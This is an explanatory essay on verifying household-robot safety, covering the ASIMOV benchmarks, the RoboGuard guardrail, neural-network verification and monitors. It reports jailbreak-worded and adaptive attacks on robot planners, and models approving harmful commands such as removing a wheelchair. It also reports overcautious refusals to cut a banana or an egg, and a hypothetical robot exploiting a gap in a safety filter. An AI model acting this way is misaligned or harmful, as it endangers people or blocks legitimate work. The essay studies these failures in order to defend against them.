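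The resulting benchmark, ASIMOV, also includes questions based on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals, and ethical dilemmas drawn partly from science fiction. People voted on whether instructions were desirable, producing labels for 1,140 of the 2,273 instructions in the evaluation set. "Desirable" is broader than "safe" and partly a matter of taste, so a model's answer can differ from a label without being a dangerous mistake.

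The researchers also automated the revision of rules. A language model generates a situation in which following a rule would turn out badly, writes an amendment, and repeats the process. In the example for Asimov's First Law, a robot surgeon refuses to perform a life-saving operation because cutting would injure the patient. The amendment allows an injury that minimises harm. This makes the law more sensible, but the robot now has to estimate and compare harms, and a wrong estimate can permit an injury that the original law forbade.

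### What the scores measure

Sermanet and colleagues gave 339 constitutions to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, and measured its alignment rate, the share of its answers that matched the human labels. They tested it in a normal mode and in a reversed mode, where they told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still follow the constitution. The reversed mode shows how much guidance the constitution gives when the model's own judgement can't be trusted. The headline rates average the two modes.

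| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, 10 rounds of amendment | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules, 5 rounds of amendment | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, 10 rounds of amendment | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

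The top rate of 84.3% comes from the best of the 339 constitutions, so it probably slightly overstates how well the method works. Amendment raised the rate for the 32 generated rules from 68.7% to 80.6%, but most of that gain came in the reversed mode. In normal mode, the model did worse with the unamended rules than with no constitution, although the comparison is imperfect because the model was asked a vaguer question when it had no constitution. Amendment made Asimov's laws perform worse.

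Longer constitutions tended to do better in the reversed mode. The researchers suggest this is because specific rules depend less on the model's sense of right and wrong. Models with good and bad values would interpret "Do not exit the fenced area" the same way, but not "do what a good person would do". However, few people would review 300,000 characters of rules, and processing them before each decision would slow a robot down. A much shorter constitution, with 32 rules inspired by science fiction and about 12,500 characters, reached 82.3%.

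### A rule that must never be broken

Even in normal mode, 12.3% of the answers were wrong with the best constitution. Suppose a household robot checks 200 instructions a day, two of them dangerous, and errs at that rate on both kinds. It would approve a dangerous instruction about once every four days and refuse about 24 harmless ones a day. Difficult cases are more common in the benchmark than in an ordinary day, so the real rates might be much lower. The alignment rate also combines dangerous approvals with needless refusals, and a designer who wants to know how often the robot would break a rule needs a separate figure for dangerous approvals.

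A designer can reduce the number of dangerous instructions approved by making the check stricter. The model outputs a probability that an instruction breaks the constitution, and the robot could refuse anything above a threshold such as 5%, but it would then also refuse harmless instructions more often. In a live demonstration, the model rejected cutting a banana because its constitution included a rule to avoid damaging fragile items. It also rejected cutting an egg, which it classified as a living thing.

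Repeating the check doesn't help much if the errors are systematic, because a model that misreads a rule in one kitchen will probably misread it there again. Sermanet and colleagues say that no perfect constitution exists, and that theirs are for research and not for uses that require safety guarantees.

### Newer tests and newer models

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a successor that separates several abilities the first benchmark combined. Five people labelled each of its written scenarios, and the researchers dropped those on which the raters disagreed too much. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely injury in 92.3% of the scenarios on average. A robot most needs the ability to judge how a proposed action would change the risk, since it has to choose actions. That was harder, and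 the best model was right only 74% of the time.

In another test, models were given short generated videos and had to identify the last moment when a humanoid could have prevented an injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.2 m in that time.

The models did worst with rules about the robot's own body. Under one such rule, each arm can carry 10 kg, heavier objects need both arms, and the robot can't lift anything over 20 kg. The models had to point to the objects in a picture that the robot was allowed to lift. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of the answers included a forbidden object. Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on 200 examples that list every object and mark it as allowed or forbidden before giving the answer. This model broke fewer rules than any of the others they compared, so some of the weakness came from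 a lack of relevant training.

They hope that such improvements will let AI systems meet standards such as ISO 13849-1, which grades the reliability of a machine's safety functions. The standard's second-highest grade requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. An error rate per question isn't directly comparable with a failure rate per hour, but the gap is too large for any plausible conversion to close.

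Google DeepMind has released two generations of robot models since then. In July 2026 it introduced ASIMOV-Agentic (Google DeepMind, 2026), a benchmark for the model that plans a robot's steps and passes each one to a movement network. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the benchmark tests whether the planner enforces safety constraints, monitors its surroundings, judges whether a task is physically possible, and asks a person when it is unsure. They also report that the planner ER 2 stopped a humanoid when someone came near and let it resume only when the area was clear. The model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), nevertheless forbids safety-critical use. This includes use in areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property, which comes close to describing parts of ordinary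 housework.

In November, Parada (2026) announced the next version in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. The new version uses Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest general model, to supervise the robot's decisions. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that the system resisted 99.5% of the disguised unsafe orders in a new test, compared with 82% for ER 2. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, relaying a report by Ars Technica, gives 98.8% and 73.5% for a test of 1,500 prompts. Both pairs of figures show a large improvement, but at 98.8% the system would still fail on 18 prompts.

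Infobae also reports that safe completion of tasks rose by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people, and notes that nobody outside the company has verified these results. Without the starting rates, readers can't tell how often the robot still does something unsafe.

Independent tests are less reassuring. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) evaluated six recent models, including Gemini 4 Argon, as robot controllers. In its examples, Claude Opus 5.5 drops a phone into water and GPT-6 Astra carries a cup of milk over a power strip. Neither action requires a malicious user or breaks a limit on speed or force. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* mentions earlier tests by Robocurve, in which robots exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27% of trials. One of the dangerous tasks was putting a can of flammable material on a hob.

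### RoboGuard

All these systems rely on a language model to apply the rules when they make a decision. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboGuard, which reduces that reliance by using a language model to interpret the rules and an exact procedure to enforce them. Safety training of the language model has proved unreliable on its own in robots, so RoboGuard treats every plan as potentially unsafe.

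Before deployment, a designer gives RoboGuard a few rules in English and a list of the actions the robot can perform. In the main experiments the rules were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically, and to avoid potentially hazardous areas.

As the robot moves, it uses its cameras and laser scanner to map the scene as a graph. Some nodes are regions the robot can drive to, and others are objects, including people. A link between two regions means the robot can travel between them, and a link between an object and a region means the robot can reach the object from there.

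A separate language model then reads the rules and the map. The researchers shield it from the user's request, so the wording of a request can't influence it. It takes the rules one at a time, reasons in steps about what each means in this scene, and writes constraints in linear temporal logic, a formal language of the kind used for shields. If φ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the constraint from rule i, the full specification is

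φ_safe = φ⁽¹⁾ ∧ φ⁽²⁾ ∧ … ∧ φ⁽ⁿ⁾,

where ∧ means "and".

Finally, software turns φ_safe into an automaton, a simple machine with a fixed set of states, some of them marked as accepting. The automaton reads the proposed plan one action at a time and moves between states. If it finishes in an accepting state, the plan goes ahead. Otherwise the software rejects the plan and returns the safety specification instead.

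### Two rooms

Suppose a flat has a kitchen and a bathroom, and the robot's only action is to go to one of them. Its plans are then sequences of goto(kitchen) and goto(bathroom). The map shows a person in the bathroom, and the designer's rule is to respect privacy. The shielded model might write

G(¬goto(bathroom)),

where G means "always" and ¬ means "not".

The automaton for this constraint needs two states, "fine" and "broken", and only "fine" is accepting. It starts in "fine" and stays there whenever it reads goto(kitchen). If it reads goto(bathroom), it moves to "broken" and can never leave.

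- The plan "goto(kitchen)" ends in "fine", so the robot carries it out.
- The plan "goto(kitchen), goto(bathroom)" ends in "broken", so the robot doesn't carry it out, whatever reason the planner gave for it.

Constraints can also concern the order of actions. Suppose the bathroom is empty, the only exit from the flat is in the kitchen, and the rule is not to block exits. The shielded model might write

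G(goto(kitchen) → F(¬goto(kitchen))),

where → means "implies" and F means "eventually". A robot that goes to the kitchen must later go somewhere else. The plan "goto(kitchen)" now fails, because the automaton finishes while it is still waiting for the robot to leave. Adding goto(bathroom) at the end makes the plan acceptable.

### The theorem and its condition

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the checking stage always returns a plan that is safe according to φ_safe, whatever plan the language model proposes, even if the model is confused or under someone else's influence. The proof relies on a one-to-one translation from plans into temporal logic and on an existing method for reconciling conflicting specifications.

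The approach needs φ_safe to match what the designer meant. If the shielded model fails to connect a person in a bathroom with privacy, it writes no constraint, and the automaton accepts goto(bathroom). The theorem still holds because the plan satisfies every existing constraint. The same happens if the camera fails to detect the person and the map shows an empty room.

The list of actions limits what φ_safe can express. In the two-room example, goto(kitchen) is the same action whether the robot is carrying a towel or a pan of boiling water. Ravichandran and colleagues also say that temporal logic may not suit cases where the robot's dynamics are critical to safety, which control barrier functions handle better.

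The experiments fit this division. The researchers ran 70 harmful requests of seven kinds, such as blocking an emergency exit or entering a hazardous area, in each of three simulated environments. When the requests were worded to defeat the planner's own safety training, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that went ahead from 92.3% to under 2.5%. The rate rose to 5.2% when the requests were designed with full knowledge of the guard's internal state. RoboGuard allowed all the harmless tasks, such as finding a seat or checking whether a door was closed.

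The automaton enforces whatever constraints it receives, so the remaining failures came from missing or inappropriate ones. In some runs, for instance, the shielded model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In the office-building tests, 4.3% of unsafe plans got through with step-by-step reasoning and 12.8% without it.

On a physical wheeled robot, RoboGuard blocked all 35 harmful requests and allowed all ten harmless ones. Zero failures in 35 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%. One run began with no person on the map, so no constraint protected anyone. When the robot found somebody, the shielded model wrote a constraint that stopped the robot from driving towards them.

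RoboGuard also makes its interpretation of the rules visible. A person who reads G(¬goto(bathroom)) can tell what the robot will not do and notice if a constraint is missing. A designer can change the rules for each site. For a disaster-response robot, the researchers dropped the privacy rule, since the robot has to look for people, and added a rule against obstructing first responders.

### Harms that models do not recognise

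A rule such as "do not harm anyone" is only as good as the model's idea of harm. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University, describes how researchers at that university, King's College London and the University of Birmingham tested that idea in popular language models. They gave the models everyday scenarios, such as helping in a kitchen or assisting an older adult at home, and asked about instructions that involved injury, abuse or breaking the law.

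Every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The models overwhelmingly approved taking a wheelchair, crutch or cane away from its user. People who rely on such aids compare this to having a leg broken. Several models also called it acceptable or feasible for a robot to intimidate office workers with a kitchen knife, or to photograph someone in the shower without consent. These tests predate the current models, which may do better.

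The result is directly relevant to RoboGuard's condition. If the shielded model classifies moving a wheelchair as tidying up, φ_safe will contain no rule about wheelchairs, and the automaton will pass the plan. A designer could add "never take away a mobility aid", but only if someone thought of it first. That rule would also need exceptions, because someone who has just got into bed may want the robot to fold the wheelchair and put it by the wall. The robot has to distinguish this from leaving the person stranded.

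The researchers conclude that language models should not be the only systems controlling physical robots, and call for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine. Passing a benchmark would not provide that certification. *ARC* (2026) argues that ASIMOV-Agentic checks a model's behaviour under test conditions but doesn't certify a whole system or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. *From bits to atoms* (2026) similarly calls text-only safety tests a useful but limited guide to how safely robots act.

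### Modular guardrails

These limits are an argument for using several separate guards. The *Science Robotics* researchers recommend three kinds of protection, according to GRASP Lab: explicit rules in the model's prompt, safety checks at several stages of the system, and training on data about safe and unsafe actions. One of them, George Pappas, gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine over a mug and dangerous over a hand. A check on the instruction "pour the water" can't distinguish the two cases, but a later check that detects where the hand is might.

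Google DeepMind uses a similar design, with semantic, physical and operational safeguards. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others may cover. Zhu and colleagues add three gates to a robot's planner.

How much the layers help depends on whether they fail in the same cases. If two guards each miss 10% of dangerous plans and their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. If they miss the same plans, the second guard adds nothing. In the RoboGuard experiments, the planner and the shielded model were both GPT-4o. Shielding protected the shielded model from the wording of the request, but if one model overlooked a danger involving wheelchairs, the other probably would too. In LEASH, the planner and all three gates follow the same safety policy, so they could all miss a harm that the policy omits.

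A force limit and a language model fail for different reasons, so they work well together against harms that involve force. But a force limit does not stop a robot from gently wheeling an empty wheelchair out of its user's reach. To prevent harms like this, every layer needs some understanding of the situation, and designers can write exact constraints only for cases they have foreseen. "Keep out of the bathroom while someone is in it" can be a constraint in the sense of premise 3 if the robot can reliably detect people, but "Do not harm anyone" is still an instruction, because its effect depends on the model that interprets it.

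## Proving that a robot keeps within a constraint

Premise 4 is that someone can verify that the robot obeys its constraints. When a neural network controls the robot, a proof could cover the network alone, the network together with a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings, or only a small monitor that checks each action the network proposes. Only the last approach currently works with networks as large as those in household robots.

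### Networks on their own

A verifier for neural networks takes a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the output. It tries to prove that every input in the range gives an output that meets the condition, or to find a counterexample. Testing can't prove this, because a range of real numbers contains infinitely many inputs.

Suppose a tiny network sets a robot's speed in metres per second from x, its distance in metres to the nearest object:

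speed = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5).

The designer wants a proof that the speed never exceeds 0.6 when x is from 0 to 1. The simplest method bounds the two terms separately. The first is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so the speed is at most 1, which is too weak to prove the 0.6 limit. The bound is loose because the first term reaches 1 only at x = 1, where the second term is 0.5.

Splitting the range fixes this. Below 0.5, the second term is zero, so the speed is at most 0.5. Above 0.5, slices 0.1 wide are enough. For example, between 0.7 and 0.8 the first term is at most 0.8 and the second is at least 0.2, so the speed is at most 0.6. The full proof takes six slices. A better verifier cancels the two x's above 0.5, which leaves a speed of exactly 0.5, so it needs only two slices.

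Real verifiers combine both ideas. But each max(0, …) term in a network can be on or off, so every extra term can double the number of cases. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly.

An annual competition tests the tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 sets of problems for them to attempt. The table below shows some of these, with the laundry robot added in the last row for comparison. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

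| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simple model of a drone | 275 | 6 numbers |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 numbers |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 pixel values |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 pixel values |
| Laundry robot's policy | About 5 billion | Several camera images, joint positions and an instruction |

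The laundry robot's policy is about 36 times the size of the largest competition network, and the competition includes problems that tools may fail to solve in the time allowed. The two vision transformers are a closer comparison, because VLAs are also transformers, and the laundry policy is about 65,000 times their size. The designers kept these two networks shallow and narrow to make verification feasible, and the networks classify only about 60% of small photographs correctly.

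Besides size, another obstacle is the condition to be proved. The competition's condition for the vision transformers is that the classification stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its range. If a robot turns its head slightly, most pixels change by far more than that. Nobody knows how to write "the toy is not on the stove" as a condition on pixel values.

One set of problems partly avoids this by adding a second network that generates road images from the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that vary the scenery. The verifier can then check that the distance the first network estimates from an image is close to the distance used to generate it. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

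The verifiers themselves can be wrong. The competition's organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one, and they include some problems designed to catch faulty tools.

### Networks in a loop with a physical model

A robot's movement changes what its network receives next, so a proof about safety over time has to account for this feedback. Using equations for how the robot moves, the verifier starts from a set of possible positions and speeds and computes a set that contains every position and speed the robot could reach by the next control step. It then repeats the calculation from that new set. If none of the sets touches an obstacle, the modeled robot cannot hit one during those steps.

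*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports how four tools performed on twelve problems of this kind. The networks had at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. In one problem, a simplified robot has to avoid an obstacle for six seconds and finish in a goal region. One tool, CORA, took 412 seconds to prove that the robot would do this with a network trained in the ordinary way, and 2.3 seconds with a network trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. A second tool, JuliaReach, could verify only the network trained on sets. Designers can therefore make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it.

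The tools also find real faults. JuliaReach showed that the controller of a simulated aeroplane can break its limits within 0.7 seconds. The tools fail on other problems. In one, a spacecraft must keep within a speed limit for 40 seconds while it approaches another spacecraft. Simulations suggested that the controller was correct, but none of the tools could prove it for the full range of starting states.

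Verification is difficult partly because each computed set is slightly too large, and the excess carries over to the next step. If the sets grew by 5% at every step of a tenth of a second, they would be about 11 times too wide after five seconds and five trillion times too wide after a minute. Some controllers counteract this growth by steering nearby states towards each other, but a verifier can show that they do so only if it keeps its sets tight enough.

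Folding a shirt takes minutes, involves cloth, and depends on camera images. Even if the network were small enough to verify, nobody has equations that a verifier could use to describe how the robot's actions change the cloth and the camera images it acts on next.

### What ModelPlex proves and what it checks

ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, builds on the Simplex design, in which a switch can replace the network with a simple fallback. It adds a proof that the switching rule is correct and a check that the physical world is behaving as the proof assumes. Platzer's *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains how it works.

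The designer starts with a model in two parts, which repeat any number of times. The control part lists the actions that the robot may choose in each situation. The physics part consists of differential equations for what happens next. The statement to prove is

start → [(control; physics)*] safe.

In words, if the starting condition holds, then the safety condition holds after every possible run, whichever permitted actions the network chooses. The proof therefore doesn't involve the network itself, and it applies whether the network has 275 parameters or five billion.

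Platzer's teaching example is a ball dropped from height H that bounces without losing speed. The claim is that it always stays between the floor and H. Let x be its height, v its velocity and g the strength of gravity. The proof rests on an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout:

2gx = 2gH − v², with x ≥ 0.

- At the start, x = H and v = 0, so both sides equal 2gH.
- In flight, the left side changes at the rate 2gv. The right side changes at −2v × (−g), which is also 2gv, so the two sides stay equal.
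- A bounce turns v into −v, which leaves v² unchanged.

Since v² can't be negative, x never exceeds H. In the model, x is assumed to stay at or above zero, because the ball can't pass through the floor.

The program KeYmaera X checks proofs like this one. Its critical core has fewer than 2,000 lines of code, few enough for people to inspect closely, although KeYmaera X usually relies on other software for the arithmetic. Engineers have used it on obstacle avoidance for ground robots, railway control, and the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X.

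ModelPlex then derives two checks from the model and its proof. Before the robot acts, a controller monitor tests whether the proof covers the proposed action. If it doesn't, the robot takes a safe fallback action. After the robot acts, a model monitor tests whether the equations allow the measured result.

The model monitor is needed because a correct proof can rest on a false model. A real ball dropped from one metre hits the floor at 4.43 m/s. If it keeps 90% of its speed, it leaves at 3.98 m/s, but in the model it leaves at 4.43, so the monitors report a violation. The real ball will not exceed H, but the proof no longer applies to it. A designer could repair the model by allowing any loss of speed at the bounce and replacing the equals sign in the invariant with ≤. The same proof then works, because a slower bounce only makes the right side larger.

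These checks use exact real numbers, which a robot's processor can't represent. VeriPhy, another tool from Platzer's group and collaborators, solves this problem by converting the monitors into machine code, with a chain of proofs that the code preserves the guarantee. The resulting sandbox checks and corrects the actions of a separate, unverified controller and flags any departure from the model.

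Sensor errors cause a further difficulty, because a monitor compares the sensors' measurements with the model. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to robots that can't observe their state exactly. The designer still has to bound the errors, and if a sensor missed a person altogether, the error would exceed most such bounds.

### When reality leaves the model

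A model monitor detects a false assumption only after the assumption has made a measurable difference, so detection helps most when the robot can still respond safely. In the earlier braking example, the monitor would detect the wet floor soon after the brakes came on, too late to prevent the collision.

Fulton and Platzer (2018) combined these monitors with learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*. Their method can apply the monitor during training, so that the robot tries only actions the proof permits. A robot that receives the monitor only at deployment has to work under restrictions it never practised with. Platzer reports that feedback from the monitor during training speeds up learning, although the policy may come to depend on the monitor's corrections. The safety proof applies to the learned policy as long as the world matches the model. When it doesn't, the robot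 has no safety guarantee, and it stops pursuing efficiency and tries to return to a situation that the model describes.

Fulton and Platzer's *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) replaces the single model they used the year before with a list of candidate models. The robot takes only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate, and after each action it discards the candidates that failed to predict the result. For instance, an obstacle might stand still, move in a straight line or weave from side to side. The robot keeps clear of all three possible paths until its observations rule some of them out. It can also choose safe actions that help tell the candidates apart.

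Their theorem is that the robot never breaks the constraint if one candidate on the list is accurate. This holds because an accurate candidate always predicts correctly, so the robot never discards it, and every action the robot takes is therefore safe under an accurate model. The theorem also assumes that some action is always safe under all the remaining candidates. A long list makes that harder to satisfy, since braking might be the only safe response under one candidate and swerving the only one under another.

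In a cruise control simulation where an unknown factor distorted the car's acceleration, the new method had no crashes over 1,000 training episodes, while the 2018 method had 204. The candidate models included this kind of distortion, so the experiment confirms the theorem but doesn't test its main assumption.

If every candidate model is wrong, the robot may discard them all. Fulton and Platzer's basic algorithm allows any action that no remaining model rules out, so it would then allow every action. A deployed robot would need another rule for that case, such as stopping, but a humanoid in mid-stride has no simple way to stop.

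A monitor of this kind is the strongest available support for premise 4, because it gives an exact guarantee whatever the network does. The guarantee covers constraints on quantities such as distance and speed. Like RoboGuard's theorem, it assumes that another component has already identified the objects correctly, and that component is usually an unverified network.

### Failure-free hours

For the parts of a robot that nobody can prove anything about, engineers have to rely on statistics. Suppose each hour of operation carries the same small probability p of a dangerous failure, independently of the other hours. The chance of n hours without a failure is then

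(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

If a robot fails at a constant rate of p per hour, the probability of seeing no failures in n hours falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n failure-free hours, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n per hour. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure with more than 95% probability.

The top grade of the machine-safety standard ISO 13849-1 requires less than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. To show this by testing alone, a company would need about 30 million failure-free hours. A fleet of 10,000 robots working eight hours a day would take a little over a year to log them. If one failure occurred, the company would need about 47 million hours in total.

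Even thirty million hours may contain little evidence about the situations that matter most. If 2% of the robots work in homes with toddlers, they contribute 600,000 hours, and the bound for those homes is one failure per 200,000 hours, fifty times weaker than the bound for the whole fleet. The hours also aren't independent, because all the robots run the same software and would share any flaw in it.

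Retraining makes this worse. Hours of operation are evidence only about the policy that ran during them, and training can change a network's behaviour in situations nobody intended to affect. A network retrained to fold collars properly might also reach across the table differently. If the company updates its 10,000 robots every week, each version accumulates 560,000 hours before it is replaced, so the upper bound on the failure rate never gets below about one failure per 190,000 hours.

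The company could argue that successive versions are similar enough for evidence about one to apply to the next. To support that argument, it would have to know how often an update introduces a dangerous failure, which would require data on many updates.

Proving a property of the monitor avoids most of this problem. The proof covers any permitted action the network might choose, so it still holds after retraining, provided the monitor and the robot's hardware stay the same. Statistical evidence about the sensors is less secure, because a retrained policy may take the robot to places, or hold its arm at angles, where the cameras make different mistakes. Fulton and Platzer describe a similar division between proof and testing in *Safe AI for CPS*. They consider it intractable to establish the safety of modern autonomous systems by testing alone, and they value proof because it rules out large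 classes of error and leaves less to test.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Verified monitors need a model that people write by hand for one kind of movement. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend the approach to AI systems in general, under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Their scheme has a specification, a world model and a verifier, and the bouncing ball is a small example of it. The specification is "stay between the floor and H", the world model is the ball's equations, and the verifier is KeYmaera X.

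The scheme allows for uncertainty about each part. A designer may use a set of world models, as Fulton and Platzer did, or a probability distribution over them. The world model only has to cover all the future effects that bear on the specification, and where possible it should overestimate what could happen. The repaired invariant for the ball overestimates in this way, because it allows every possible loss of speed instead of predicting the right one.

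Overestimates make a guarantee more secure but the robot less useful. If a model allows people to move in any direction at any speed up to a sprint, a robot that must never touch them may be unable to enter a room they are in.

People can't write models by hand for everything a household robot might do, so some researchers propose learning them. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned models that a verifier can analyse. The AI system would build a symbolic summary of its world as it gathers experience, with a measured error between the summary and the full model. The paper is a research agenda, supported by earlier results on parts of the problem.

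A measured error is useful only if it is very small. Suppose the model's probability for any event at each step is within δ of the true one. Over a task of T steps, the real chance of breaking the constraint can then exceed the modelled chance by up to about Tδ. With 1,000 steps and δ = 0.0001, a policy that never breaks the constraint in the model could still break it in 10% of real tasks. To guarantee fewer than one violation per million tasks, δ would have to be below one in a billion. By the 3/n rule, checking this from experience alone would take billions of observed steps, which would have to cover the situations the robot will later meet.

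A good average prediction score is even weaker evidence that a robot keeps within a constraint. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys 163 works and concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety. Errors can also enter through the robot's observations, its memory, or how it evaluates and carries out plans, and later training can make them permanent.

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, with £59 million in funding and David Dalrymple as director. The plan was to use AI to help experts write world models and specifications, and to build a "gatekeeper" that checks other AI systems against them.

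### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Tegmark and Omohundro make the much stronger claim that people can model physical, digital and even social systems precisely as formal systems and define exact limits on what may happen in them. They believe provable safety is the only path to advanced AI that people can be sure of controlling. They distinguish a world that happens to be safe from one that people have extremely strong reasons to expect to be safe. They also expect the work to become routine as AI gets better at proving theorems and researchers learn to extract what a network has learned.

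Andrew Dickson disputed this in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that proofs are about symbols, and that any model of the physical world is an approximation. The harms that people fear most, he wrote, involve things like human bodies and societies, which nobody can model in enough detail to prove much about. Even with a perfect model, a prediction would require starting conditions that nobody can measure completely.

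A proof doesn't need exact measurements of the starting conditions, because it can cover a range of them. In the robot problem that CORA solved, the proof holds for every starting position in a small square. But wider ranges make the proof harder. JuliaReach could verify the flight of a simulated drone only when the range of starting values was reduced to a hundredth of its original width.

The point about approximation is correct, and Platzer says much the same about his own method. A safety proof about a model applies to a real machine only to the extent that the model fits the machine. He therefore measures the fit while the machine runs. This is useful because it reveals false assumptions that would otherwise go unnoticed, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot can still avoid harm.

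Dickson's objection about complexity is the hardest to answer. Designers can avoid modelling a human body by choosing a simpler constraint, such as a limit on the force of contact. Someone then has to show, using medical and experimental evidence, that the limit prevents injury. For some harms, no simpler constraint exists. A proof that a robot will never serve a person food that makes them ill would need a model of the food, the person's allergies and what they have already eaten. AI that is better at proving theorems wouldn't supply those facts.

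*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a related objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. He doubts that anyone could prove an advanced AI safe in the real world, partly because a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physics changes. This matters little for a household robot, because Newton's laws still predict an arm's motion accurately after a century of revisions to physics. The robot is far more likely to encounter a wet floor than conditions in which those laws fail. Goertzel also suggests that such a proof might be possible only for an imaginary system that needs an infeasible amount of computation, and the results on small networks give this some support.

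Premise 4 therefore holds for a constraint on motion if a monitor enforces it, a tested model describes the robot, and the sensors' errors stay within known limits, but it doesn't yet hold for a constraint whose meaning depends on recognising a situation.

### Undecidability

Some critics argue that verification is impossible in principle. The best-known version of this argument, *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, 2021), relies on Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually finish or run forever.

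No checker can always decide whether a robot's program would ever harm someone. If one could, it could also decide whether any harmless program P finishes, by checking a new program that runs P and then strikes the nearest person. The new program causes harm if P finishes and causes none if P runs forever. But Turing showed that nothing can decide, for every P, whether P finishes.

Matthias Englert and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a thought experiment. A robot must choose between two options, and the morally right one depends on whether a certain program will finish. No algorithm can make the right choice in all such cases.

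Both arguments are valid, but they rule out only a method that works for every possible program. An engineer needs to verify only one robot and can choose a design that is easy to check. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation. A plan with a fixed number of steps over a finite list of actions has only finitely many outcomes in RoboGuard's automaton. Turing's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from checking such systems, but it matters more for a robot that can rewrite its own program.

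The same reply applies to motion. No general procedure can decide the safety of every system that combines software with continuous movement, but engineers have used KeYmaera X to prove many particular systems safe, sometimes by supplying an invariant that it couldn't find. Once they have the invariant, much of the remaining work is arithmetic that a computer can always settle in principle, though the computation can take far too long in practice. Platzer notes that writing out every case of ACAS X would have produced about half a trillion of them, so the researchers verified a general rule and separately compared the system's decisions with it.

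Tegmark and Omohundro's proof-checking hardware offers another way around the problem. It only has to check the robot's proof that an action is safe, not decide whether an arbitrary action is safe, and checking a finite proof always finishes. If the robot can't find a proof, the hardware blocks the action. Undecidability will therefore sometimes make the hardware block a safe action, but it will never make the hardware approve one that breaks the specification in the model. For a household robot, the practical question is how many ordinary movements it could prove safe quickly enough to be useful.

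## Checking what goal a robot has learned

A monitor that checks every action can keep a robot's arm away from a person even if nobody knows what the robot is trying to achieve, so a proof about the monitor gives no information about the robot's goal. Premise 4 covers only constraints, but the conclusion is that people can trust the robot to pursue its goals. For that, they would also need a way to check the goals.

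### Two robots that clear the table

Suppose two household robots learned to deal with dirty cups in the same kitchen. During training, they earned 100 points for each cup they put in the dishwasher and lost one point per second. A trip to the dishwasher took 40 seconds. A trip to the rubbish bin took only 15, but a safety filter blocked every attempt to use the bin, so every cup that left the table ended up in the dishwasher.

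One robot, the loader, came out of training disposed to get cups into the dishwasher. The other, the clearer, came out disposed to get cups off the table. Written as rewards, the two dispositions value the options like this:

| | Dishwasher | Bin | Leave the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loader | 60 | −15 | 0 |
| Clearer | 60 | 85 | 0 |

While the filter is on, both robots put the cups in the dishwasher, so nobody can tell them apart by watching where the cups go. If an owner switches the filter off, the clearer starts throwing cups away. Even with the filter on, if someone leaves a laundry basket beside the table, the clearer can fill it with cups because the filter has no rule about laundry baskets.

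A log of blocked actions might reveal the difference, since the clearer may keep proposing the bin. But a policy that practised for a long time with the filter on may have stopped proposing it, because those attempts were never rewarded. It could then keep using the dishwasher after the filter is removed, until it learns through further practice that the trip to the bin is shorter. A robot that compares its options at run time could switch to the bin immediately.

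If the filter works, it prevents the harm involving the bin whatever goal the robot has learned. The goal still matters for any harms the filter's designers left off their list.

### Goal misgeneralisation

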